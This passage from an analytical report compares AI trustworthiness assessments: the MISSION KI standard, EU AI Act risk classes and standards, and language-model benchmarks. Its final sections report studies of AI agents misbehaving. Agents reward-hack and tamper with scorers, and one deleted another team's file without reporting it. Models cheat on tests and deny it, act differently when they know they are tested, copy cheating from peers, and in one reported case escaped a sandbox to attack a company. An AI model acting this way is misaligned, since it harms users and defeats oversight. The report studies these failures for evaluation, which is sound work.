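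In the catalogue, developers propose a target and defend it, whereas under the MISSION KI standard the protection requirement determines the grade they need. Developers then have less to argue and write, but the initial rating of the protection requirement matters more. Companies can assess themselves and outside validation is optional, so a company that rates its protection requirement too low also lowers the grade it needs.

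The OECD describes the result as a plausibility check. A pass means the documented measures appear appropriate to the need, but the standard does not quantify the residual risk. The result applies only to the version assessed and lapses if the system's purpose changes, its surroundings change materially, or the developers modify it significantly. The project has released a free, open-source tool that guides companies through the assessment and stores their evidence, which should make it easier to repeat the assessment after each major update.

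## The European Union: from seven requirements to risk classes

The MISSION KI standard covers only low-risk AI because the EU's AI Act sets requirements for riskier systems. The EU started from attributes in 2019, when an expert group published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which starts from risk. Under the Act, a system's use determines its risk class, and most of the attributes become legal duties for high-risk systems.

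### Seven requirements and a questionnaire

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission, defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Its guidelines rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system reaches its results). *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* lists the seven requirements that the group derived from them:

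- human oversight, and respect for people's ability to make their own decisions
- safety and technical robustness
- privacy and sound handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, including diversity and non-discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

The guidelines' list of attributes already contained judgements about risk. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, found the words "acceptable" and "unacceptable" at several important points in the guidelines. A robust system, for example, has to prevent "unacceptable harm". If two principles conflict and no trade-off is ethically acceptable, developers should not proceed with the system in that form.

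The 2019 guidelines included a checklist for developers. Its questions included whether developers had estimated the impact of a system that "provides societally unacceptable results (for example discrimination)", and whether they could tell if a system was making an unacceptable number of inaccurate predictions. After organisations had tried out the checklist, the group published a revised version in 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary self-assessment with questions under each of the seven requirements.

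The developers of the invented screening tool would have to answer no to both questions, so the checklist could have alerted them to the missing bias analysis. But developers decide whether to use the list, answer the questions themselves, and choose what to do about a bad answer. They also decide what "unacceptable" means, so a team that saw nothing wrong with shortlisting 20% of men and 14% of women could complete the list without noticing a problem.

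### Why the Commission turned to risk

In a 2020 White Paper, the Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". It wanted rules that would give people the confidence to use AI, and a voluntary list could not bind the companies that people had most reason to distrust.

A law that applied all seven requirements to every system would have burdened makers of spam filters as heavily as makers of medical devices. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues explain in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a risk-based approach lets regulators concentrate on the most dangerous applications without stifling the rest. They contrast it with a rights-based approach, in which rules protect people regardless of how risky the regulator thinks a system is.

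The EU published the finished Act in July 2024. It has four classes:

| Class | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Certain kinds of manipulation, social scoring and predictive policing | The Act bans them |
| High risk | Hiring, education, law enforcement, medical devices | Duties on risk management, data, documentation, oversight and performance |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, AI-generated images | People must be able to find out that AI is involved |
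| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No binding duties, only voluntary codes of conduct |

General-purpose models, which have no single use, have separate duties.

### A class that depends on use

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product that other EU safety laws cover, such as a lift or a toy, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended purpose may be on a list of uses in eight areas. Hiring is on the list, so the screening tool is high-risk.

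Canada's assessment calculates a level for each system. The EU's legislators instead made one judgement for each kind of use, based on how severe and how probable the harm could be. A CV-screening tool that treated men and women alike would therefore still be high-risk. One advantage of this approach is that assessors should usually agree on whether a tool is for hiring, even if they would disagree about how much harm it could do. Another is that a vendor can't move its tool to a lower class by documenting safeguards, as a Canadian department can with its system.

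However, a list of uses is rather crude. Laux and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which people trusted a government chatbot less when it answered questions about parental support than when it explained how to sort waste. Neither use was on the Commission's proposed high-risk list. Legislators can also mistakenly impose duties on harmless systems.

To limit that second kind of error, the Act lets providers (the companies that develop or sell a system) decide that a listed system poses no significant risk. Orwat and colleagues think this gives providers considerable leeway. The vendor of the screening tool might argue that the tool only prepares a human decision. That argument would be hard to defend when recruiters rarely overrule the tool, and the Act does not offer the exemption to systems that profile people.

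### How attributes become duties

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life:

1. Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that one can reasonably foresee.
2. Estimate and evaluate those risks.
3. Reduce them through the design, through safeguards, or by informing and training users.
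4. Test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand.
5. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Repeat the process as evidence from actual use comes in.

The procedure resembles the one in Guide 51, but harm here includes violations of fundamental rights, such as denying a woman an interview because of her gender.

Articles 10 to 15 cover attributes:

| Article | What the provider must ensure | The screening tool |
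|---|---|---|
| 10 | Suitable data, and checks for possible bias | Complete data documentation, but no bias analysis |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Needs to describe the risk management and justify the performance measures |
| 12 | Automatic records of what the system does | Would help to trace a disputed ranking |
| 13 | Clear information for whoever uses the system | The employer needs to know how accurate the rankings are, and for whom |
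| 14 | Effective human oversight | Recruiters can overrule the tool but seldom do |
| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Nobody has measured how many well-qualified women it misses |

The duties apply separately, and the Act has no rule for averaging them. The tool's energy records would hardly count, because environmental well-being, which was part of one of the seven requirements, has no article of its own in this part of the Act. The Act only encourages providers to adopt further requirements voluntarily.

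VDE's questions about oversight give credit for good records of the recruiters' decisions. Article 14 also goes further than this, requiring providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. The vendor would struggle to show that the oversight is effective if it knew that recruiters accepted nearly every ranking.

However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If women don't apply because of how the employer words its advertisements, the provider does not have to address that.

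Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. The vendor of a hiring tool can do the assessment without an outside auditor and then put the CE mark on the product. If the vendor assesses this screening tool honestly, it should fail because it lacks a bias analysis. After launch, the vendor must keep monitoring the tool. Public authorities can demand corrections or withdraw it from the market, and people who suspect a breach can complain to them.

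### The European standards

The Act does not specify how much residual risk is acceptable or what level of accuracy is appropriate. Much of the detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. Companies that follow these standards may presume that their systems meet the corresponding requirements, according to the Council of the EU's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025).

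CEN and CENELEC could have adapted international standards, but their joint AI committee declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness with ISO and IEC. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) reported that the reason was "the specificities of the European context". The committee's resulting draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), excludes "managing risk faced by organizations" from its scope. The AI Act protects the applicant whether or not she sues, whereas ISO 31000 is about risk to an organisation's own objectives.

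The European draft therefore returns to the safety engineers' definition of risk. It takes much of its vocabulary from medical device standards and adds fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts when it can affect people's health, safety or rights.

The draft asks the provider to set criteria for acceptable risk, then identify hazards and the scenarios in which they could cause harm. After reducing the risks, the provider compares the remaining risks with the criteria, first individually and then for the system as a whole. Foreseeable misuse can be unintentional, so a vendor should consider that recruiters may follow the ranking because they are short of time.

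The criteria must be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Although an annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, the vendor of the screening tool would still decide how large a gap between equally qualified men and women is acceptable.

The trustworthiness framework covers only logging, transparency and human oversight, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal. Bias, data quality and cybersecurity have separate standards. A buyer who heard that a CV tool followed the "AI trustworthiness framework" could easily make the mistake of assuming that somebody had checked it for discrimination.

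In July 2026, only the quality management standard had been published, and the other main standards were still in development. The first part of the trustworthiness framework had gone out for comment on 28 May, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The risk management draft was also open for comment.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on AI standards by letting them skip the formal vote if the response to the consultation was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. If a standard skips the vote, the committee addresses the comments only in the next version. A women's organisation that objected to how a standard treats bias could therefore see it published unchanged.

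### The new dates

The high-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses, including the screening tool
- August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover

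The duties on risk management, data and human oversight stay the same. The requirement to tell people they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026 as planned. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The delay gives the standards committee time to finish, but it also gives employers another 16 months to use CV tools that have not gone through the assessment. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments for a different reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU postponed this problem without solving it.

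### Whether acceptable risk is enough for trustworthiness

Laux and colleagues argue that the Commission equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They base this on the 2021 proposal, which promised a high level of trustworthiness through conformity assessments. Those assessments are meant to keep unacceptable risks off the market, and Article 9 requires the remaining risks to be acceptable. On this view, a system is trustworthy if someone, usually an employee of the developer, has accepted its risks.

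They object that a label cannot settle a product's trustworthiness before it goes on sale, because institutions have to maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability. The proposal also gave no defined role to the people a system evaluates. A vendor could find the screening tool's risks acceptable without asking any of the women who might lose an interview. This omission fits poorly with the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness, which refers to stakeholders' expectations.

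Laux and colleagues also doubt that the law would produce well-placed trust. They searched for research on trust in public-sector AI and found 541 papers, but only nine empirical studies met all their criteria, and none had participants from the EU. In one of these studies, by Aoki, people in Japan were more likely to trust a nursing-care plan that AI had helped to prepare if they were told that a human was still involved in the decision.

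Laux and colleagues point out that a promise of human involvement may raise trust even if the human has little or no effect on the outcome. The employer with the screening tool could truthfully tell applicants that a recruiter makes every decision. Applicants would probably trust the process more, although the recruiters rarely change the outcome.

Part of the criticism seems too strong. Article 9 requires continuous risk management, and authorities can act against a system after its launch, so the law does not rely on a single judgement. It also requires suitable data, documentation, logs and human oversight, even if the vendor considers every remaining risk acceptable.

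Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, interpret the Act more favourably. They see its requirements as "proxies of trustworthiness" within a larger arrangement of companies, users and authorities that gives people grounds for trust. On their reading, meeting the requirements is evidence of trustworthiness, not its definition. They accept that the standard proxies are inadequate for experimental systems that companies test under a regulator's supervision or in real-world conditions, and they think trust in those systems has to be participatory.

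This is a plausible account of the law's purpose, but a proxy needs the same scrutiny as any other indicator. Someone would have to show that hiring tools with a CE mark treat applicants better than tools without one. That evidence cannot exist yet, because the duties for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027.

Independent auditors could make the proxies more convincing, but Laux and colleagues note that the proposal let developers choose and pay their auditors, which would give auditors a reason to be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

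### Who decides what is acceptable

Orwat and colleagues focus on the judgement of which risks are acceptable. In occupational safety, scientists can measure the dose of a chemical at which workers start to fall ill, and regulators can use this to set a limit. Researchers can similarly find out why a CV-ranking tool places women too low, but they cannot determine how large a gap is acceptable, because that is a value judgement.

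Suppose that 1,000 well-qualified women apply each year and one vendor allows a gap of 5 percentage points, while another allows 10.

| Vendor's limit | Additional well-qualified women who may miss the shortlist each year |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 50 |
| 10 points | 100 |

The last column compares the women with equally qualified men. Both vendors could follow the draft standard if they had set and justified their criteria properly. Orwat and colleagues object that fundamental rights are universal, so the protection people receive should not depend on how much risk a company is willing to accept. Like Kaminski, they doubt that anyone can meaningfully quantify many rights violations.

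Courts and parliaments normally decide when someone may restrict a fundamental right. They ask whether the restriction has a legal basis, is necessary, and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. A vendor instead weighs the right against its own costs and profits. It is likely to reduce the risk only to the level it chose, without considering whether the employer should use such a tool at all.

Orwat and colleagues argue that standards bodies are not a good substitute because they do not represent society, some groups cannot afford to take part in them, and they have little experience of interpreting fundamental rights. They also warn that standards might prescribe procedures without setting acceptable levels, which would encourage companies to concentrate on compliance. The 2026 draft on risk management does not set these levels.

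The strongest reply is that elected legislators made the largest value judgements themselves when they banned some practices and listed the high-risk uses. Orwat and colleagues accept that the bans achieve part of what they want. But neither the bans nor the list determines how much discrimination a permitted hiring tool may cause.

A limit that suits a lift may not suit a hiring tool, which is a good argument against setting one limit for everything. NIST and Fraunhofer IAIS left thresholds open for much the same reason. But this does not mean that each vendor should choose its own limit. The Commission can adopt "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, so it could set a limit for hiring tools after consulting employers and applicants.

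Finally, authorities can reject the vendor's judgement, and discrimination law still applies. This protects applicants to some extent, but usually only after the harm has happened. It also leaves companies uncertain. The vendor must tell the employer about the remaining risks, and an employer that misunderstands or ignores the warning could be sued for discrimination.

The standards process is still disputed. CEN and CENELEC say that their consultations are open to all national members and stakeholders. But on 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). More transparency would let outsiders see who argued for which rule, but it would not by itself give applicants a say in the limit.

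### When a modified system counts as a new one

Even a sound assessment can go out of date. If the screening tool's vendor retrains the model every month, the employer may be using a rather different tool in June from the one that passed in January. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

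It can be hard to say when a change has gone that far. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During a respiratory disease outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes the explanations. The hospital's engineers make further changes. The provider insists it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

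The paper proposes to settle such disputes with attributes. A system remains the same if three things do:

- its function, such as ranking CVs
- its trustworthiness profile, meaning the requirements it has to meet, such as accuracy and fairness
- its trustworthiness level, which combines its results on those requirements

The level has a few broad steps, such as high, medium and low. Small fluctuations within a step don't matter, but a system that drops to a lower step should be considered for reassessment. The paper argues that tracking every attribute separately would cause too many alarms, and that a temporary decline in one attribute may be tolerable if the others remain high.

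That last point brings back the problem of averages. Suppose the vendor retrains the screening tool after correcting its ranking, with these invented scores from 0 to 1:

| Version | Accuracy | Fairness | Explainability | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the assessment | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| After retraining | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.4 |

The average has not changed, so a vendor using it could keep the old certificate even though the tool has become much less fair. The lowest score has fallen sharply and would prompt a new assessment. The proposal permits either rule, because the steps can be based on any combination of scores. For example, a vendor could put every version with a fairness score below 0.6 on the lowest step.

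The profile could also lead a vendor to put off correcting a bias to avoid the cost of another assessment. If the correction adds a fairness requirement that the original assessment did not include, the profile changes and the tool counts as new. The vendor could avoid reassessment by describing likely corrections in the first assessment, since the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance.

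The same method could show whether two systems are the same at a given moment. The Act has no rule for this when a system is not part of a regulated product. Suppose a vendor sells the screening tool under two names, and an authority finds that one version discriminates. If both versions have the same purpose, profile and level, the authority could require the same correction for both without a second investigation.

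The paper offers its proposal as a concept, not a validated compliance procedure. The weights and steps depend on the application and their designer, and a vendor could make the steps so wide that no update would cross one. The paper therefore recommends that providers declare and justify their rule in a standard format, so that an authority could check whether the screening tool's fairness could fall from 0.7 to 0.4 without triggering a new assessment.

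## Language models: benchmarks of attributes and benchmarks of hazards

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's risk class depends largely on its purpose. A large language model has no single purpose, since the same model can rank CVs, write code and answer medical questions. To compare such models before deciding how to use them, people usually turn to benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

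Attribute benchmarks score a model on dimensions such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy. Two early ones are DecodingTrust (2023) and TrustLLM (2024). Hazard benchmarks divide harms into categories, such as help with weapons, and count how often a model responds harmfully in each category. Examples include AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, and AIR-Bench 2024.

The two kinds can rank the same models differently. In this invented example, testers give two models three attribute tests and 1,000 dangerous requests:

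| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 90 | 70 |
| Fairness | 80 | 80 |
| Privacy | 85 | 75 |
| Average of the three | 85 | 75 |
| Harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous requests | 60 | 10 |
| Harmful answers that help with weapons | 1 | 5 |

Model A scores higher than model B on the attribute benchmarks but gives six times as many harmful answers. It may know more than model B and also be more willing to help with any request. The developers of model B may have trained it to refuse questionable requests, which would reduce its harmful answers without adding to its knowledge.

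A count of harmful answers does not measure risk, because it leaves out how severe the harm could be, how many users would make such requests, and what they could do with the answers. For example, model A might give 60 harmful answers, most of them insults, while model B gives ten, half of them about weapons.

### Two attribute benchmarks with opposite results

TrustLLM scores models on six dimensions and divides these into 31 narrower ones, including hallucination rates and privacy leakage. DecodingTrust has eight dimensions, three of which are kinds of robustness. Both use many sets of test questions.

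*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to judge a model's answers. For a multiple-choice question, testers can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without having it write anything. For written answers, they can compare the text with a reference answer, run the answer if it is code, or ask another language model to judge it. A model can get different scores from its probabilities and its written text, so testers need to record which they used.

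Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, gives the results of both benchmarks. Four models appear in both, if we count TrustLLM's "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5. The DecodingTrust averages here are plain averages of its eight scores:

| Model | TrustLLM average | DecodingTrust average | TrustLLM fairness | DecodingTrust fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 63.7 |
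| GPT-3.5 | 65.6 | 72.5 | 43.8 | 77.6 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 55.3 | 74.7 | 39.4 | 100.0 |
| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 41.1 | 60.6 | 48.7 | 85.5 |

The two benchmarks rank the first three models in opposite orders, partly because of the attributes each one includes. TrustLLM includes truthfulness, on which GPT-4 scored 80.7 and Llama-2 scored 36.5. DecodingTrust includes toxicity, on which Llama-2 scored 80 and GPT-4 scored 41.

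Both benchmarks score fairness, but the fairest of the four models on one is the least fair on the other. The comparison covers only four old models, and the versions may not match exactly, but at least one of the two scores must measure something narrower than its name suggests. Four of DecodingTrust's eight models got a perfect 100 for fairness, including one that scored 18 for toxicity. This may be because a weak model can treat all groups equally by giving everyone the same useless answer.

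### Turning attributes into one score by sampling preferences

A buyer who has eight scores for each model still has to choose one model. Steinle, of the US research organisation MITRE, proposes to do this by simulating a panel of users who value different things:

1. The user states how much each attribute matters and how confident they are about it. These answers set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of weights that add up to 1.
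2. Software draws many sets of weights, for example 10,000.
3. For each set, it calculates a weighted sum for every model and records which model wins.
4. A model's score is the share of draws that it won.

In symbols, the score of model $m$ is

$$P_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[m = \arg\max_k \sum_c w_{jc}\,x_{kc}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of draws, $w_{jc}$ is the weight of attribute $c$ in draw $j$, and $x_{kc}$ is model $k$'s score on that attribute. The bracket is 1 if model $m$ wins the draw and 0 otherwise. With three attributes, parameters of 1, 1 and 1 represent no preference and little confidence, while 5, 3 and 3 represent a moderately confident preference for the first.

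Steinle compared the method with plain averaging, which ignores what a user wants, and with Pareto optimality, which removes a model only if another model beats it on everything. Pareto optimality left at least 11 of TrustLLM's 21 models and seven of DecodingTrust's eight, which doesn't help a buyer much.

Preference sampling always produced a winner, as averaging does unless there is a tie. Its advantage over averaging is that the winner can change with what the user values. Steinle tried seven sets of preferences, and the same model won on both benchmarks for four of them. GPT-4 won on both for a user who cared most about robustness, as did Llama-2 for one who cared most about privacy. The winners differed between benchmarks for a user who cared most about fairness, and for users who combined robustness with either privacy or fairness.

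The method has a drawback for balanced models. In this invented example, the user has no preference between two attributes:

| Model | Fairness | Privacy | Average | Share of draws won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Z | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0% |

Either X or Y is always slightly better than model Z, so Z never wins and its score is zero. But a user who needs at least 0.5 on both attributes could use only Z. Something similar happened with TrustLLM. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, had the second-highest average but won no draws. A model from Open Assistant was 17th by average but won 9.8% of the draws, mainly because it did best on fairness.

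Steinle acknowledges that the method gives no credit for coming a close second. The score also depends on which models are compared, since a new model similar to X would take some of X's draws. The comparison with other rules does not test whether the winning model would cause less harm in use.

### Counting successful attacks

The AI security company Gray Swan launched a hazard benchmark, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. Four areas are catastrophic risks: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other five are more general and include bias, which attribute benchmarks cover under fairness rather than as a hazard.

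For the chemical and biological tests, Gray Swan uses jailbreaks, which are messages meant to get round a model's safeguards. Some take a single message and others a longer conversation. The company finds new attacks through public competitions with cash prizes, and it keeps its test items private so that developers do not train models on them. The score is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so lower is better. These are the results for three models from November 2026:

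| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The chance per attempt can make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 attempts at the chemical test would get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards at least once with a probability of

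$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{50} \approx 0.51$$

For Gemini 4 Neon, the figure would be about 0.95. Real attempts are not independent, because a safeguard that stops one attack will probably stop similar ones. But people also learn from their failures, and Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan found the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

### How often agents cheat

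Gray Swan puts another test in its loss of control category. This test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a task to count as finished by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

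The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The results for 20 models range from 0.8% to 62.8%:

| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
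| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. This interval is so wide that small differences between the leading models mean little, but the gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be due to chance.

The models rank differently on a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting these attacks, although several other companies' models cheated less. A company whose agents read emails from strangers might reasonably choose a different model than a company whose agents repair its own software.

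Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with some of the companies it ranks. It publishes its data for free, so others can check the comparisons.

Measuring cheating requires detecting it, but Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and judgement by language models can both be unreliable. Efroni instead builds known loopholes into each task so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably detects use of the planted loopholes, but an agent could still find one that nobody planted.

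### Four dimensions of reliability

Attribute frameworks for agents examine an agent's actions as well as its final answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measure them with twelve metrics.

The study used two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that need web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers ran every task five times and tried five rewordings of each instruction. In further tests, they made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model then checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

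| Dimension | What it covers | How they calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have similar results, steps and costs | Variation between the five runs |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with rewording, faults and new formats | Success rate under the change, divided by the normal rate, up to a limit of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
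| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | 1 minus the rate of violations times their average severity |

Part of the consistency score measures whether the agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it runs a task. For a task with a success rate of $p$, this part is $(2p - 1)^2$. An agent that succeeds in all five runs gets 1, one that succeeds in four gets 0.36, and one that succeeds in three gets 0.04. An agent that fails every time also gets 1, because the formula measures consistency separately from success.

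The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averages hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the first three dimensions and commits a severe violation, such as deleting someone's database, in 1% of its tasks. A severe violation has a weight of 1, so the agent's safety score is 0.99. Including that score would raise the average from 0.80 to about 0.85 despite the violations.

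The separate safety score still combines frequency with severity, as the risk priority number in FMEA does. A mild violation has a weight of 0.25, so an agent with mild violations in 4% of its tasks also gets 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report the rate and the severity separately, which is more useful to anyone mainly concerned about severe failures.

The evaluation covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability improved only slightly, although the models became much better at the tasks. Agents' confidence came to match their success rates more closely, and recent models broke fewer rules. But many models still did noticeably worse on reworded instructions, and most remained inconsistent from one run to the next.

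These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one set-up, so a company with different tasks could see a different pattern. How much reliability an agent needs also depends on its use. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but it could be unacceptable if it issued refunds unsupervised.

### Eight dimensions and three vetoes

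Raza and colleagues, at the Vector Institute in Toronto, want one framework to cover language models, agents, and models that handle images or sound. Their framework adopts the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness and has eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Testers score each benchmark by its own method, then convert the result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent).

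The framework reports a profile of eight bands with no overall score. A user who needs a single number can calculate a weighted average, but has to declare and justify the weights before seeing the scores. This stops a developer from using the results to choose weights that favour its own model.

Three rules override the normal bands:

- If the measured contamination, meaning overlap between the test and the model's training data, reaches 0.40, the benchmark result is void.
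- If at least 20% of an agent's actions are unsafe, its band for safety is 0.
- If an agent seeks human confirmation less than 80% of the time when it should, its band for oversight is at most 1.

The second rule uses a count of hazards to limit the grade for an attribute. The safety dimension also includes ordinary hazard benchmarks, such as the rate at which attacks on a model succeed. The framework therefore combines attributes with hazards. It also requires more evidence for more capable models and riskier uses.

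The thresholds need more justification. An agent with an unsafe-action rate of 19% would not trigger the override, although its normal band could still be low. Few employers would accept that rate from software with access to their email. Raza and colleagues call empirical validation "an essential next step", so it is too early to know whether the bands separate safer systems from more dangerous ones.

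### Whether the scores measure safety

Researchers found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks largely track general capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning. A developer can therefore report progress on safety without having worked on it. TrustLLM's ranking of the four models above, with GPT-4 first and Vicuna last, looks much like a ranking by capability.

Results from Rabanser and colleagues suggest that robustness, safety and the match between confidence and success generally improve with model size. Consistency often did not improve, and smaller models frequently did as well as larger ones or better. A buyer can therefore learn something from a consistency score that a capability score would not show. A correlation with capability isn't always a defect in a benchmark, because a more capable agent may make fewer harmful mistakes, for example when it calculates a refund.

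Errors in a benchmark can also distort attribute scores. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident. An earlier check had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks. Almost every agent scored better for predictability and safety on the remaining 26 than on the full set.

Cheating causes a larger distortion of benchmark scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on an offensive cybersecurity benchmark. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Excluding those passes, the average success rate was 26.1%. Dreadnode, the company that published the study, also told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0%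 to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five frontier models (the most advanced available) it tested on cyber tasks. When asked about it, most gave answers that did not acknowledge the cheating. These results do not contradict Gray Swan's 0.8%, because the models and tasks differ, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model's cheating rate will stay the same from one job to another.

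### From the test to real use

Models often recognise that they are in a test and may behave differently outside it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. The agents had to decide how to respond to things like warnings and restrictions. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety.

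Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to the results, but telling it the test's purpose shifted them substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Part of the score therefore reflects how well a model predicts what the testers want to see. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

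Testing one agent at a time may understate hazards, because agents increasingly work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When they saw a cheat that the checking system had accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

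A model with a low cheating rate in a solo test could therefore cheat much more in a team with one bad example. Vaid's experiments changed only what the agents saw, so they are strong evidence that exposure causes cheating. Faisal describes an incident outside an experiment, in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scoring program.

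Hsu and Arnesen come closest to testing predictive validity, but they compared behaviour in particular situations, not the harm that followed. Neither Steinle nor Rabanser and colleagues checked their scores against later incidents.

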